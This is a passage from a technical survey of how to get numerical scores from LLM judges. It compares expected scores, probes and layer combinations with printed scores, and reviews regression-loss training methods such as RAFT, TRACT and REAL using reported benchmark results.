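Before an LLM prints a score, each of its layers computes a vector, called a hidden state, for every token. The last layer's hidden state determines the probabilities of the next token. If the hidden states or the probabilities predict human ratings better than the printed score does, users could get better scores without retraining the model.

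### Four alternatives to the printed score

In the table, *p*(*k*) is the model's probability for score *k*, and *h*ₗ is the hidden state of layer *l* at the position just before the score.

| Method | Formula | Access needed | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected score | Σ *k* *p*(*k*) / Σ *p*(*k*) | Probabilities of the score tokens | None |
| "Yes" probability | *p*("yes") | Probability of one token | None |
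| Combined layers | Σ *k* *q*(*k*), with *q* from all layers | All hidden states and the output weights | None, or a small set |
| Linear probe | *w* · *h*ₗ + *b* | Hidden state of one layer | Yes |

Calculating the expected score includes dividing by the total probability of the valid scores, because models also give some probability to other tokens. Suppose two texts both average 4 among the valid scores, but other tokens receive 5% of the probability for one text and 30% for the other. Without the division, their scores would be 3.8 and 2.8.

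For the "yes" probability, the prompt asks whether an answer is good and allows only "yes" or "no".

Lai, Zheng and colleagues (2025) combine layers in a method called LAGER, which they present in *Beyond the Surface*. An LLM normally computes the logit of score *k* as *u*ₖ · *h*, where *h* is the last layer's hidden state and *u*ₖ is the list of output weights for that token. LAGER applies the same output weights to every layer and adds up the results:

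*z*(*k*) = Σₗ *a*ₗ (*u*ₖ · *h*ₗ), and *q*(*k*) = exp(*z*(*k*)) / Σⱼ exp(*z*(*j*)).

The layer weights *a*ₗ can all be equal, or a researcher can tune them on a small set of human ratings.

A linear probe has the same form as a regression head, but training it leaves the model unchanged. The score logits are also weighted sums of a hidden state. They differ from a probe mainly in that their weights are learned during the model's own training rather than fitted to labels afterward.

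Methods that combine layers or use probes require open weights. Many commercial models don't expose even their token probabilities, so users can estimate the expected score only by averaging repeated samples of the printed score. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.8 points, an average of 16 samples has a standard error of 0.2 points.

### Mean against mode

The mean minimises squared error, as explained in earlier sections. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, tested whether taking the mean of a judge's distribution also helps it pick the better of two answers. They used four judges, with and without written reasoning, and had each judge either score the answers or choose between them directly. The mean was more accurate than the mode in 92 of 120 comparisons.

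The next table shows results for pointwise scores from 1 to 9 on RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs. A tie counts as half right. The last column gives the average standard deviation of the score distribution, in points on the scale.

| Judge | Reasoning first | Accuracy, mode | Accuracy, mean | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | 84.0% | 88.0% | 0.82 |
| GPT-4o | Yes | 85.1% | 87.4% | 0.31 |
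| Llama 3.1 8B | No | 72.2% | 79.3% | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Yes | 69.6% | 72.7% | 0.48 |

Nearly all of the gain from using the mean score instead of the most likely one comes from breaking ties. Without reasoning, GPT-4o's most likely scores tied in 17% of pairs, and the mean picked the right answer in 72% of those. Because a tie already counts as half correct, breaking these ties adds 0.17 × (0.72 − 0.50), or 3.7 percentage points, out of a total gain of 4.0. For Llama, the same calculation gives 6.7 of 7.1 points. A longer scale did not eliminate ties, at least for GPT-4o, whose most likely scores still tied in 20% of pairs on a 99-level scale.

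Written reasoning narrows the distribution because the model commits to one line of argument before it gives a score. Suppose half of the explanations a judge might write lead to a 4 and the other half to an 8. Its overall average is 6, but once it has written one explanation, nearly all the probability is on one of the two scores, so the expected score computed at that point is close to 4 or 8. Averaging over several sampled explanations would restore the spread but takes more computation. For GPT-4o, reasoning improved the mode slightly and made the mean slightly worse. These judges date from 2024 and wrote only brief explanations. Longer reasoning may narrow the distribution further, so that the mean adds even less information.

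The mean can also do worse than the mode. Lai and colleagues found that switching from the mode to the mean lowered Llama 3.3 70B's average Spearman correlation with human ratings from 0.519 to 0.495. *JudgeMoE* (2026), a study of how to combine judges' outputs, reported a higher correlation when it used printed and probability-based scores together (0.367) than when it used printed scores (0.263) or probability-based scores (0.310) alone.

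### Contradictions between scores and choices

Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *TrustJudge*, argue that a judge's printed scores contradict its direct comparisons because the printed scores discard information. They prove that two score distributions can have the same most likely score but different expected scores, as in the earlier example of texts A and B. But the expected score also discards information, since it is 3 both for a distribution with all its probability on 3 and for one with 1/3 on 1 and 2/3 on 4. The theorem therefore can't show whether the most likely score or the expected score is closer to human ratings.

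*TrustJudge* tested each judge on 10,800 pairs of answers and counted a contradiction whenever the judge's separate scores for two answers didn't match its direct comparison of them. The paper's own method takes the expected score on a 100-point scale.

| Judge | Contradictions, printed score from 1 to 5 | Contradictions, *TrustJudge* |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 23.3% | 14.9% |
| GPT-4o | 28.0% | 22.6% |
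| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.7% | 23.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 58.8% | 49.3% |

Part of this improvement is automatic, because a pair counts as a contradiction if its two scores tie but the judge prefers one answer in the direct comparison. Breaking these ties at random would remove about half of these contradictions without adding any information about quality. The gain in accuracy was much smaller. With Llama 3.1 70B as the judge, the new score was closer to the reference score than the old one in only 52% of cases on the 5-point scale and 55% on the 100-point scale.

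The last judge in the table is a reasoning model built on the same 8-billion-parameter Llama. *TrustJudge* suggests that training on mathematics damaged the model's ability to judge. If so, reading the score from its probabilities can recover only part of the lost ability.

### "Yes" probabilities, probes and combined layers

Girrbach and colleagues call scores taken from probabilities or hidden states "latent judges". In the table, the first number in each cell is the accuracy on pairs of answers, averaged over ten collections. The second is the Pearson correlation with ratings by people or GPT-4, averaged over up to seven collections. The scores that models write out as text run from 1 to 10.

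| Judge | Printed score | Expected score | "Yes" probability | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selene-1 70B | 0.78 / 0.63 | 0.82 / 0.64 | 0.74 / 0.52 | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.76 / 0.61 | 0.80 / 0.60 | 0.75 / 0.53 | – |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.74 / 0.59 | 0.80 / 0.59 | 0.76 / 0.52 | 0.80 / 0.46 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.74 / 0.53 | 0.64 / 0.29 | 0.78 / 0.46 | 0.78 / 0.48 |
| Prometheus-v2 7B | 0.66 / 0.36 | Failed | Failed | 0.73 / 0.40 |

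For the first three judges, the expected score improved accuracy on pairs but left the correlation with ratings almost unchanged. This again suggests that it mostly breaks ties.

For every judge that could produce "yes" probabilities, these correlated worse with ratings than its printed scores did, because most of the probabilities were close to 0 or 1. For example, a good answer might get 0.95 and an excellent one 0.999, which puts them in the right order but with almost no gap. Converting each probability to log-odds, log(*p* / (1 − *p*)), would widen the gap by giving 2.9 and 6.9. This might improve the correlation, but it can't improve the accuracy on pairs, because the order stays the same. Two of the judges were also less accurate on pairs with "yes" probabilities than with their printed scores.

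Qwen3's expected score was much worse than its printed score, with a correlation of −0.06 with human ratings from BiGGen Bench, compared with 0.47 for the printed score. Girrbach and colleagues attribute this to poorly calibrated output probabilities. Tokenization may also contribute. Qwen models write 10 as two tokens, "1" and "0", so a program that reads only the next token would count a 10 as a 1. A probe avoided the problem by using hidden states instead of output probabilities. Prometheus did not follow the prompts for the expected score or the "yes" probability, but a probe on it beat its printed score on both measures.

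The probes were trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers labelled with the help of GPT-4. A second set was trained on pairs in which a strong model's answer was simply labelled good and a weak model's bad. The second set's average accuracy was within one percentage point of the first's, so probes do not always need careful quality labels.

LAGER can work without labels. The next table shows the Spearman correlations with human ratings that Lai and colleagues report, averaged over three collections and over prompts with and without reasoning.

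| Judge | Most likely score | Expected score | All layers, equal weights | All layers, tuned weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.386 | 0.429 | 0.482 | 0.484 |
| InternLM3 8B | 0.417 | 0.468 | 0.436 | 0.501 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.474 | 0.499 | 0.509 | 0.531 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.498 | 0.530 | 0.537 | 0.540 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.519 | 0.495 | 0.569 | 0.570 |

Equal weights contain no information about human ratings, so the improvement for the two Llama models must come from the models themselves. Lai and colleagues explain in slides on the method that the final layer loses fine detail about quality because it serves next-token prediction. This would support the common explanation for poor scores, but they did not compare models trained on different objectives. Averaging the layers may also help by softening an overconfident final distribution. The gain was smaller when the judge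 reasoned first. On one collection, equal weights raised Llama 3.1 8B's correlation from 0.386 to 0.472 without reasoning, but only from 0.446 to 0.456 with it.

### Preference signals that the verdict misses

A judge may also give a wrong verdict while its hidden states contain the information needed for the right one. Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, looked for such cases in 50 open-weight judges that chose between two answers. In the adversarial part of the LLMBar collection, the worse answer looks better on the surface. The judges agreed with the human label on only 45.6% of these pairs, even after averaging over both orders of the answers, while a probe on their hidden states agreed on 84.6%.

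The probe might have learned a shortcut, because always choosing the shorter answer is right for 79.9% of these pairs. Mukherjee and Sitaram therefore removed the influence of nine surface features, including length and position, from the hidden states and trained the probe again. It still reached 68.6%, compared with 50.7% for a probe trained on shuffled labels. Its lead over the verdict fell from 39 percentage points to 23.

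Applying the model's own output weights to the middle layers didn't help. Averaging the verdict over all layers gave 46.1%, about the same as the final layer alone. The hidden states contained the preference signal, but only a trained probe could extract it.

Mukherjee and Sitaram used patching, the method Vasava and Jiang applied to inserted errors, to find where the verdict forms. They copied one layer's hidden state at a time from a run on an altered input into another run and checked whether the verdict flipped. Across 41 judges, the verdict first flipped at a median of 58% of the way through the network, but it could not be decoded with the output weights until about 91%. These depths are approximate because the patching covered only ten depths and a few pairs per judge. They suggest that the verdict is often determined in the middle layers, well before the model outputs a token. If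 so, a better summary of the final probabilities would not correct a wrong verdict.

Other interventions located some of the biases. Switching off a few selected attention heads, the components that pass information between tokens, reduced the preference for answers in a particular position by 33–54%, compared with about 3% for randomly chosen heads. Removing a direction in the hidden states that encodes length eliminated the preference for longer answers but did not improve agreement with the human labels, so the wrong verdicts were not simply due to length bias.

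The experiments show that the preference signal is present and that changes to the middle layers can flip the verdict. They do not show that the judge uses the signal, nor do they identify a single layer at which the signal disappears. How early a judge's verdict could flip also had almost no correlation (0.06) with how much a probe improved on that verdict.

To predict when a probe is worthwhile, Mukherjee and Sitaram trained a classifier using only the lengths of the answers. The table shows five of their eight collections.

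| Collection | Length alone | Verdict, averaged over both orders | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 96% | 68.4% | 90.7% |
| LLMBar, adversarial | 80% | 45.6% | 84.6% |
| MT-Bench | 62% | 69.7% | 75.6% |
| JudgeBench | 52% | 54.5% | 54.8% |
| HH-RLHF | 49% | 58.2% | 55.5% |

Across all eight collections, a simpler probe tended to improve more on the raw verdict where the length classifier was more accurate (Spearman correlation 0.90). As a rule of thumb, they recommend probes when length alone predicts at least about 75% of the labels. Some correlation is expected, because a probe trained on the labels can also use length. On RewardBench 2, the length classifier outperformed the probe.

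The JudgeBench results conflict with those of Girrbach and colleagues, whose probe on Qwen3 14B reached 90% on the same benchmark. The two teams trained their probes differently, but the gap is large enough that the 90% figure needs confirmation.

Mukherjee and Sitaram found no advantage in reading hidden states for pointwise scores. They tested judges that scored single answers against a rubric on two collections in Indian languages. Using the hidden states changed the correlation with human scores by between −0.053 and +0.017. Each collection had only 80 human scores, which is little data for training a probe, so the null result is stronger evidence against reading other layers without training than against probes. Mukherjee and Sitaram reconcile it with LAGER's gains by arguing that hidden states help only where the output stage introduces the error.

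### Format and bias inside the network

The output stage introduces some errors. In an example from *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues, 2026), Gemma 3 12B was given two matching descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake. It rated their similarity 3 out of 5, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar.

Feldhus and colleagues traced the connections inside five open models that mattered for ratings and for yes-or-no labels. They started from a run on a prompt with a wrong rating, restored the most important connections from a run with the right one, and measured how far the expected rating recovered. In 21 of 25 combinations of model and task, restoring 200 connections or fewer recovered nearly all of the difference. Ratings and labels shared components in the middle and later layers, then used separate ones near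 the output. Feldhus and colleagues conclude that the judgment is shared and that inconsistency between ratings and labels arises when the model converts it into a particular format, but making the formats consistent would not correct a wrong judgment.

Biases can enter earlier. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, added cues to answers without changing their content. A note that most reviewers had found the answer unhelpful lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score by 1.56 points on a scale of 1 to 10. They recorded the hidden states with and without a cue, took the typical difference as a direction *v*, and changed the hidden state during scoring to

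*h*′ = *h* + α*v*.

Adding the direction to answers without the cue reproduced the lower scores, and subtracting it from answers with the cue returned the scores nearly to their original level. Random directions of the same length had at most a tenth of the effect. The direction for a different type of bias had 40–50% of the effect, so the directions are partly specific to each bias.

The same directions helped predict which scores a cue would lower by at least one point. On three new benchmarks, the prediction identified the lowered score in a pair of one lowered and one unaffected score 82% of the time, compared with 63% for an LLM that saw only the text. Xu and colleagues point out that steering shows that the direction can change a score, but not that cues normally act through it. If they do, the expected score will also be biased, because the model computes its probabilities from hidden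 states that already contain the bias.

### Read-out, labels or knowledge

Neither an expected score nor an equal weighting of the layers uses labels, so when either beats the printed score, the better estimate must already have been in the model and the fault is in the read-out. In *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes*, Maiya, Liu and colleagues (2025) provide similar evidence for choices between two answers. Their probes trained without labels consistently beat the same models' calibrated written judgments.

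A probe trained on labels is weaker evidence, because the labels add information about what the raters value. *JudgeBreak*, a benchmark with 95 evaluation settings, gives an extreme example. On creative writing, reward models agreed with expert preferences only 11–15% of the time, while probes reached 96%. Reversing the reward models' choices would have given 85–89%, so the labels mainly had to supply which kind of writing the experts preferred. Across all settings, probes on Qwen3 32B averaged 78.1%, compared with 70.1% for the best reward model or a prompted GPT-5.4, but they came first in only 43 of the 95.

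A fair test of a method that uses internal states compares it with one that has the same labels but sees only the output probabilities. *Human-Residual Steering* (Lyu, Do and Pergola, 2026) made this comparison with Qwen2.5 7B on 14 sets of human judgments, measuring the distance between the model's distribution and the raters' distribution, where 0 means identical. The distance was 0.565 without correction, 0.377 with the best correction of the output probabilities and 0.352 with small trained adjustments to one layer's hidden state. Correcting the output probabilities therefore achieved 88% of the improvement that came from adjusting the hidden state.

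If no method recovers a signal, the model may have misread the text or may not have learned what the raters value. Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, found signs of the second problem in 42 judges. On subjective rubrics, the judges agreed with each other as much as people did, but their agreement with people was only 58–66% of the level between people. Training spread the judges' scores out without bringing them closer to the human pattern. Most of the gap closed on a rubric with a verifiable answer. A probe can also fail when the signal is present, because the probe had too few labels or the signal is not linear. Human disagreement limits what any method can recover, and in *JudgeBreak* every method stayed near chance where annotators disagreed about quality.

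Pre-training and alignment training both shape the weights that turn hidden states into scores, so a fault in this read-out does not by itself show that the next-token loss caused it. None of these studies compared models that differed only in their training loss.

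## Training a judge with a regression loss

If next-token training causes the weaknesses of LLM judges, a judge trained to minimize numerical error should have fewer of them. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 test this by training the same model with a next-token loss and with a regression loss, although their main results usually combine a new loss with a new way of extracting the score from the model.

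### Squared error on the expected score

Lukasik and colleagues, who proved that a model can fit ratings closely under cross-entropy and still have a large squared error, propose a remedy called regression-aware fine-tuning (RAFT). It keeps the model's ordinary vocabulary and changes only the loss. Each training step has four parts:

1. The model reads a prompt that contains the text and stops where the score should come.
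2. The program looks up the probability *p*(*k* | *x*) of each score *k* on a short list, such as 1 to 5.
3. It computes the expected score, ŷ(*x*) = Σ *k* *p*(*k* | *x*).
4. It adjusts the model's weights to reduce the loss (*y* − ŷ(*x*))², where *y* is the true rating.

The trained judge then reports ŷ(*x*) as its score.

Suppose a text has a rating of 5, and a model gives 5 a probability of 0.3, 4 a probability of 0.5 and 3 a probability of 0.2. Its expected score is 4.1 and its RAFT loss is 0.81. If the model moved the 0.2 probability from 3 to 1, the expected score would fall to 3.7 and the loss would rise to 1.69. Cross-entropy would be 1.20 in both cases.

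RAFT constrains only the mean of the score distribution. An expected score of 3.2 can come from probabilities of 0.8 on 3 and 0.2 on 4, or from 0.45 on 1 and 0.55 on 5. Lukasik and colleagues prove that the lowest and highest ratings alone are enough to produce the best possible expected score. The drawback is that the probabilities no longer have to match how raters' scores would be distributed. With 0.45 on 1 and 0.55 on 5, a program that printed the most likely score would print 5, although the expected score is 3.2.

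A very similar loss works much worse. If training penalises the squared error of each possible score, weighted by its probability, the loss is

Σ *p*(*k* | *x*) (*y* − *k*)² = (*y* − ŷ(*x*))² + Var(*k*),

where the last term is the variance of the model's score distribution. The model can reduce this loss by putting all its probability on one score, which brings back the rounding that the expected score avoids. When Lukasik and colleagues tried it on sentence similarity, the error was more than twice RAFT's.

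### Star ratings and sentence similarity

The main tests use Gemma-2, an older open model from Google, in sizes of 2 and 9 billion parameters. One task is to predict the star rating given with an Amazon review of a wireless product, after training on 10,000 reviews. Another is to rate the similarity of two sentences from 0 to 5. The table gives the RMSE.

| Training and read-out | Reviews, 2B | Reviews, 9B | Similarity, 2B | Similarity, 9B |
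|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, printed score | 0.88 | 0.89 | 1.10 | 1.37 |
| None, expected score | 0.88 | 0.88 | 1.05 | 1.29 |
| Cross-entropy, printed score | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Cross-entropy, expected score | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Regression head, squared error | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| RAFT | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.51 |

Using the expected score barely helps the untrained judge, so its error on reviews comes mostly from the probabilities it assigns to the scores, not from how a score is chosen from them. Any fine-tuning on ratings, including with cross-entropy, helps more than using the expected score.

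The two rows that use the expected score differ only in the training loss, which is cross-entropy in one and RAFT in the other. For the smaller model, RAFT lowers the error by 30% on reviews but only 5% on similarity.

The large gain on reviews may be partly due to a weak baseline. Elsewhere in the paper, the smaller model's error after cross-entropy training is 0.83 instead of 0.70. On music reviews, three cross-entropy runs of the larger model averaged an error of 0.83, with a standard deviation of 0.35, while RAFT's runs hardly differed. For the larger model on wireless products, the expected score was also worse than the printed one, which would not happen if the model's probabilities were accurate. Cross-entropy training seems to have been unstable here. This is a practical reason to use RAFT, but it doesn't show that cross-entropy leads to the wrong answer when training succeeds.

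Predicting stars is also easier than judging quality, since reviewers usually say whether they liked the product.

### What next-token pre-training contributes

When every score is a single token, RAFT amounts to a regression head with fixed weights. It multiplies the probability of "1" by 1, the probability of "2" by 2 and so on, then adds the results. Before training, its prediction is the model's expected score, whereas a new regression head starts with arbitrary weights and large errors. Making RAFT's weights trainable did not improve it.

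To test how much RAFT depends on pre-training, Lukasik and colleagues also trained the same networks from random weights. On the wireless reviews, the smaller model's error rose from 0.51 to 0.94 with a regression head and from 0.47 to 1.85 with RAFT. Cross-entropy training failed to converge. RAFT also fell behind the regression head on the task of predicting one number from another, where it had less than half the head's error with pre-trained weights but about five times as much with random ones.

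A network with billions of weights cannot learn English from 10,000 reviews, so every method got worse. Even the regression head, trained from random weights, did worse than the pre-trained model with no fine-tuning. The ranking reversed because RAFT's advantage depends on digit tokens whose probabilities already carry some information about ratings, and next-token pre-training supplies that information.

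Lukasik and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning should stay close to the pre-training task. But Su and Lease found in April 2026 that a better regression head can beat RAFT without using the output tokens. They argue that ordinary heads lose information by averaging all the token vectors. In a 200-token text, averaging gives one wrong digit a weight of 1/200.

Their head, RELISH, learns where to look. It starts from a learned vector *r*, compares it with the vector of every token, and uses the comparison to compute a weighted average. It updates *r* with that average and repeats the process twice, so that what it found in one round can direct its attention in the next. The score is then *w* · *r* + *b*. Training uses the Huber loss, which squares small errors but grows only linearly for large ones. The language model stays frozen, and the head has fewer than 4 million weights. (*SPR-RAFT*,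 which applies RAFT to biomedical predictions such as the length of clinical trials, also freezes the model and trains only a tiny adapter.)

Su and Lease tested four models of 8 to 32 billion parameters on six datasets: two of sentence similarity, three of translation quality and one of code quality. The table gives averages over all of them, with the RMSE as a percentage of each scale's range.

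| Method | Language model | Pearson correlation | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt, printed score | Frozen | 0.550 | 25.1% |
| Linear head | Frozen | 0.444 | 23.1% |
| Two-layer head | Frozen | 0.563 | 17.8% |
| RAFT | Fine-tuned | 0.661 | 15.7% |
| RELISH | Frozen | 0.729 | 12.6% |

A regression loss does not guarantee better discrimination. The linear head trained on numerical error correlated less with the ratings than prompting the model without training did. RELISH did far better with the same kind of loss and the same frozen vectors, so the information was already in the pre-trained model, and the design of the head determined how much of it the score used. RELISH needs more ratings than RAFT, which was best with fewer than 256 examples. RELISH did better with more than 512.

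Su and Lease tested RELISH on quality estimation with the three translation datasets, but they did not run it on benchmarks for LLM judges. They name judging as a possible application and note that many judges are closed models that users can only prompt.

### Adding written reasoning

RAFT as first described outputs a score with no explanation. *TRACT* adds one by combining two losses. If *s* is the written reasoning, the loss is

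λ (*y* − Σ *k* *p*(*k* | *x*, *s*))² − log *p*(*s*, *y* | *x*).

Cross-entropy trains the model to write the reasoning and the score, and squared error moves the expected score towards the rating. The weight λ is normally 1.

The training data, called Feedback Collection, has about 100,000 answers with explanations and scores from 1 to 5, all generated by GPT-4. This creates a problem, because the model learns to score after reading GPT-4's explanations but later has to score after reading its own. On the training texts, its RMSE was 0.12 with GPT-4's explanations and 0.63 with its own. *TRACT* therefore trains in two stages:

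1. Train the model on GPT-4's explanations and scores.
2. Have it write a new explanation for every training text, and discard the score it gives.
3. Pair the new explanations with the original scores, and train a fresh copy of the starting model on them.

The last two steps make up the second stage. The final model's RMSE on the training texts was 0.45, both with the explanations used in training and with newly written ones.

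The tests used four collections of chatbot answers with ratings by people or GPT-4. The table gives the average Pearson correlation.

| Training | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, score only | 0.488 | 0.567 |
| Cross-entropy, reasoning and score | 0.557 | 0.574 |
| RAFT, score only | 0.623 | 0.642 |
| *TRACT* | 0.650 | 0.675 |

Prometheus-2 7B, a judge trained from the same Mistral model on additional data, reached 0.591. Most of the improvement over ordinary training with reasoning came from RAFT, and the reasoning added only about 0.03. For Llama, cross-entropy training on 100,000 examples hardly improved on the untrained model's expected score, which already had a correlation of 0.551.

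Squared error could not fully replace cross-entropy. When the researchers trained the model first with cross-entropy and then with squared error alone, its explanations got worse. Some were too long, and others never reached the phrase that introduces the score.

### Separating the loss from the read-out

The main comparisons change both the training loss and how the score is obtained, since the cross-entropy judges print a score and the regression judges report an expected score. Both *TRACT* and Su and Lease report results for a model trained with cross-entropy, using its expected score instead of its printed one. The first row of the table uses Mistral with the same self-written explanations throughout.

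| Test | Cross-entropy, printed score | Cross-entropy, expected score | Regression loss, expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| *TRACT*, Pearson correlation | 0.521 | 0.617 | 0.650 |
| Su and Lease, Pearson correlation | 0.572 | 0.618 | 0.661 |
| Su and Lease, RMSE | 18.9% | 17.9% | 15.7% |

On the judge benchmarks, about three quarters of the gain in correlation came from the read-out, which requires no new training. On the six datasets of Su and Lease, the read-out and the loss contributed about equally to the correlation, but the loss accounted for more than two thirds of the reduction in RMSE. A regression loss seems to improve the accuracy of the scores more than the ranking of the texts.

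The loss alone lowered the RMSE by 12% in the last row, compared with the 3% that Chen and colleagues found with tabular data, and the 30% on Amazon reviews.

### Rewarding accurate scores with reinforcement learning

*TRACT* treats every explanation the model writes as equally good. *REAL*, published in March 2026, uses reinforcement learning to favour explanations that lead to accurate scores. For each text, the model writes 16 explanations, and the program computes the expected score after each one. The reward for explanation *s* is

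*r*(*s*) = −(ŷ(*x*, *s*) − *y*)² + λ log *p*(*y* | *x*, *s*).

Ordinary reinforcement learning assumes that the reward does not depend directly on the model's weights. Here it does, because the model's own probabilities determine ŷ. The gradient therefore has two parts,

E[*r*(*s*) ∇ log *p*(*s* | *x*) + ∇*r*(*s*)].

The first makes an explanation more likely if its reward is above the average for the other explanations of the same text. The second adjusts the score directly, as RAFT does.

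*REAL* uses the same training data and benchmarks as *TRACT*. The table again gives average Pearson correlations, all computed with the expected score.

| Training | Mistral 7B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (for Mistral, a short warm-up) | 0.521 | 0.437 | 0.527 |
| RAFT with reasoning | 0.556 | 0.619 | 0.626 |
| *TRACT* | 0.632 | 0.631 | – |
| Reinforcement learning, reward for the exact score | 0.641 | 0.632 | – |
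| *REAL* | 0.679 | 0.670 | 0.710 |

For Mistral, *REAL* reduced the RMSE from 1.10 with *TRACT* to 0.97, which is still an error of about one level on a five-level scale. The gains came from the three benchmarks that differ from the training data. On the fourth, which resembles the training data, *REAL* scored slightly lower than *TRACT*.

Further tests with Mistral show how much of the improvement depends on numerical distance. All except JEPO started from the *TRACT* model, which had a correlation of 0.632.

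| Reward | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|
| Squared error of the printed score | 0.634 |
| Squared error of the expected score | 0.660 |
| Log-probability of the correct score (JEPO) | 0.663 |
| Squared error of the expected score plus log-probability | 0.679 |

For comparison, the researchers reimplemented an earlier method, JEPO. Its reward, like cross-entropy, ignores how far a wrong score is from the right one, yet it did as well as squared error alone. Squared error on the printed score barely helped. These results suggest that the main benefit comes from a reward that reflects the model's probabilities. If two explanations both lead to a printed 5, a reward based on the printed score is the same for both, even if one leaves the model 90% sure of the 5 and the other 80%. JEPO differs from *REAL* in other details, so the comparison is not exact, but the result is hard to reconcile with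 the idea that ignoring distance is the main fault of ordinary training.

Training on GPT-4's scores can also make a strong model worse, even with a better loss, if those scores are worse than the model's own judgment. On FLASK, one of the four benchmarks, Qwen3 32B had a Spearman correlation of 0.604 before this training, 0.529 after RAFT and 0.586 after *REAL*.

### A small regression model on top of a frozen judge

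Fine-tuning a judge takes many ratings and a good deal of computing. Sahoo and colleagues leave the judge as it is and correct its output. The frozen judge writes an explanation *e* and a score *b*. The program turns the explanation into a vector φ(*e*) and predicts the human rating as

*f* = θ · φ(*e*) + *a* *b* + *c*.

Training chooses θ, *a* and *c* to minimise squared error, with a penalty on large weights. If θ and *c* are 0 and *a* is 1, the prediction is the judge's own score, so in principle the correction need not make the score worse. Sahoo and colleagues call this model the least-squares judge. A second version, the multinomial judge, uses cross-entropy to learn a probability for each rating and outputs the most likely rating.

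The tests used summaries rated from 1 to 7 and chatbot answers rated on five levels. Training used 859 human ratings for the summaries and 2,030 for the answers. The table gives the mean squared error, followed by the Pearson correlation.

| Method | Summaries, Prometheus | Summaries, Llama 3.1 8B | Answers, Prometheus | Answers, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen judge | 6.35 / 0.32 | 4.70 / 0.28 | 2.23 / 0.20 | 2.19 / 0.22 |
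| Least-squares judge | 2.63 / 0.32 | 2.70 / 0.23 | 1.43 / 0.30 | 1.37 / 0.29 |
| Multinomial judge | 3.24 / 0.32 | 3.68 / 0.20 | 1.66 / 0.17 | 2.12 / 0.02 |
| Fine-tuning with cross-entropy | 3.62 / 0.37 | 3.07 / 0.23 | 2.13 / 0.34 | 2.16 / 0.23 |

The least-squares judge had the lowest squared error in every column. Even 86 rated summaries or 203 rated answers were enough to beat the frozen judges. But with all 8,590 available summary ratings, fine-tuning had the lower error. Fitting the least-squares judge for the summaries took less than a minute on one graphics processor, compared with 14 minutes for fine-tuning.

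The squared error makes the correction look better than it is. As explained earlier, even the best linear correction leaves a mean squared error of Var(*y*) × (1 − *r*²). The least-squares judge built on Llama had an error of 2.70 and a correlation of 0.225 on the summaries, so the variance of the human ratings was at most about 2.70 / (1 − 0.225²) = 2.84. Giving every summary the average rating would have produced an error equal to that variance. The frozen Llama judge, at 4.70, did much worse than this constant guess, and the least-squares judge did at best 5% better. Nearly all of the improvement came from correcting the level and spread of the scores, while the correlation fell.

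### Compression after regression training

Correlation, the main measure in *TRACT* and *REAL*, cannot detect compression. *REAL* proves that the ideal prediction and any evenly compressed copy of it both reach the highest possible Pearson correlation. RMSE would show that the scores were off, but not whether they were too close together, too far apart or at the wrong level.

Sahoo and colleagues examined the distribution of scores. On the summaries, the frozen judge never gave a 5 or a 6, although people often did. The least-squares judge did predict scores in that range, but its predictions clustered around the average rating, which was about 6 for the summaries. Sahoo and colleagues attribute the clustering to squared error. The multinomial judge, trained with cross-entropy, spread its scores more evenly over the scale.

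In the only case where these studies compare the spread of scores, the regression loss compressed them more than cross-entropy did. This isn't a fault in itself, because with a correlation of only 0.2 to 0.3, even an ideal predictor's scores would have less than a third of the human spread. The multinomial judge's scores were more spread out but had larger errors.

### New scales and inserted errors

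A judge trained with a regression loss may not be able to switch rating scales as a prompted judge can. RELISH learns to predict ratings standardized by the mean and standard deviation of one training set, so a new scale requires at least a new conversion, and retraining if raters also use the scale differently. *TRACT* and *REAL* test transfer to new rubrics, but only with scores from 1 to 5. For scales such as 1 to 100, *REAL* suggests compressing the ratings to 0–9 for training and converting the predictions back, but it does not test this method.

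Some evidence suggests that transfer to other kinds of judgment is limited. On ArenaHard 2.0, a collection of difficult chatbot requests, the Mistral judge trained with *REAL* agreed with GPT-4.1 in only 81 to 98 of 750 cases, depending on which model wrote the answers. The *TRACT* judge agreed in 56 to 85.

None of the experiments on RAFT, *TRACT*, *REAL* or RELISH described here inserts a known error into a text and checks whether the score falls. A lower average error doesn't show that a judge would pass such a test, since COMET was also trained to minimize numerical error and still reacted too little to wrong numbers in translations. RELISH would be interesting to test this way because its head can concentrate on a single token.

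The nearest exception is an experiment by Sahoo and colleagues with OffsetBias, a collection of answer pairs in which one answer is good and the other is fluent but has a critical flaw, such as being off topic. A frozen Llama judge explained and scored each answer separately, and its scores picked the good answer 61.5% of the time. A small model trained on 680 pairs then compared the two explanations and scores, raising accuracy to 80.0%. The explanations must have contained clues to the flaws that the scores did not reflect, although the small model may also have learned patterns specific to OffsetBias. The small model used a logistic loss, a form of cross-entropy, so the gain did not come from a regression loss. A Llama judge with 70 billion parameters did just as well without extra training, at 80.2%.

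## Asking for errors, comparisons or a reference answer instead of a number

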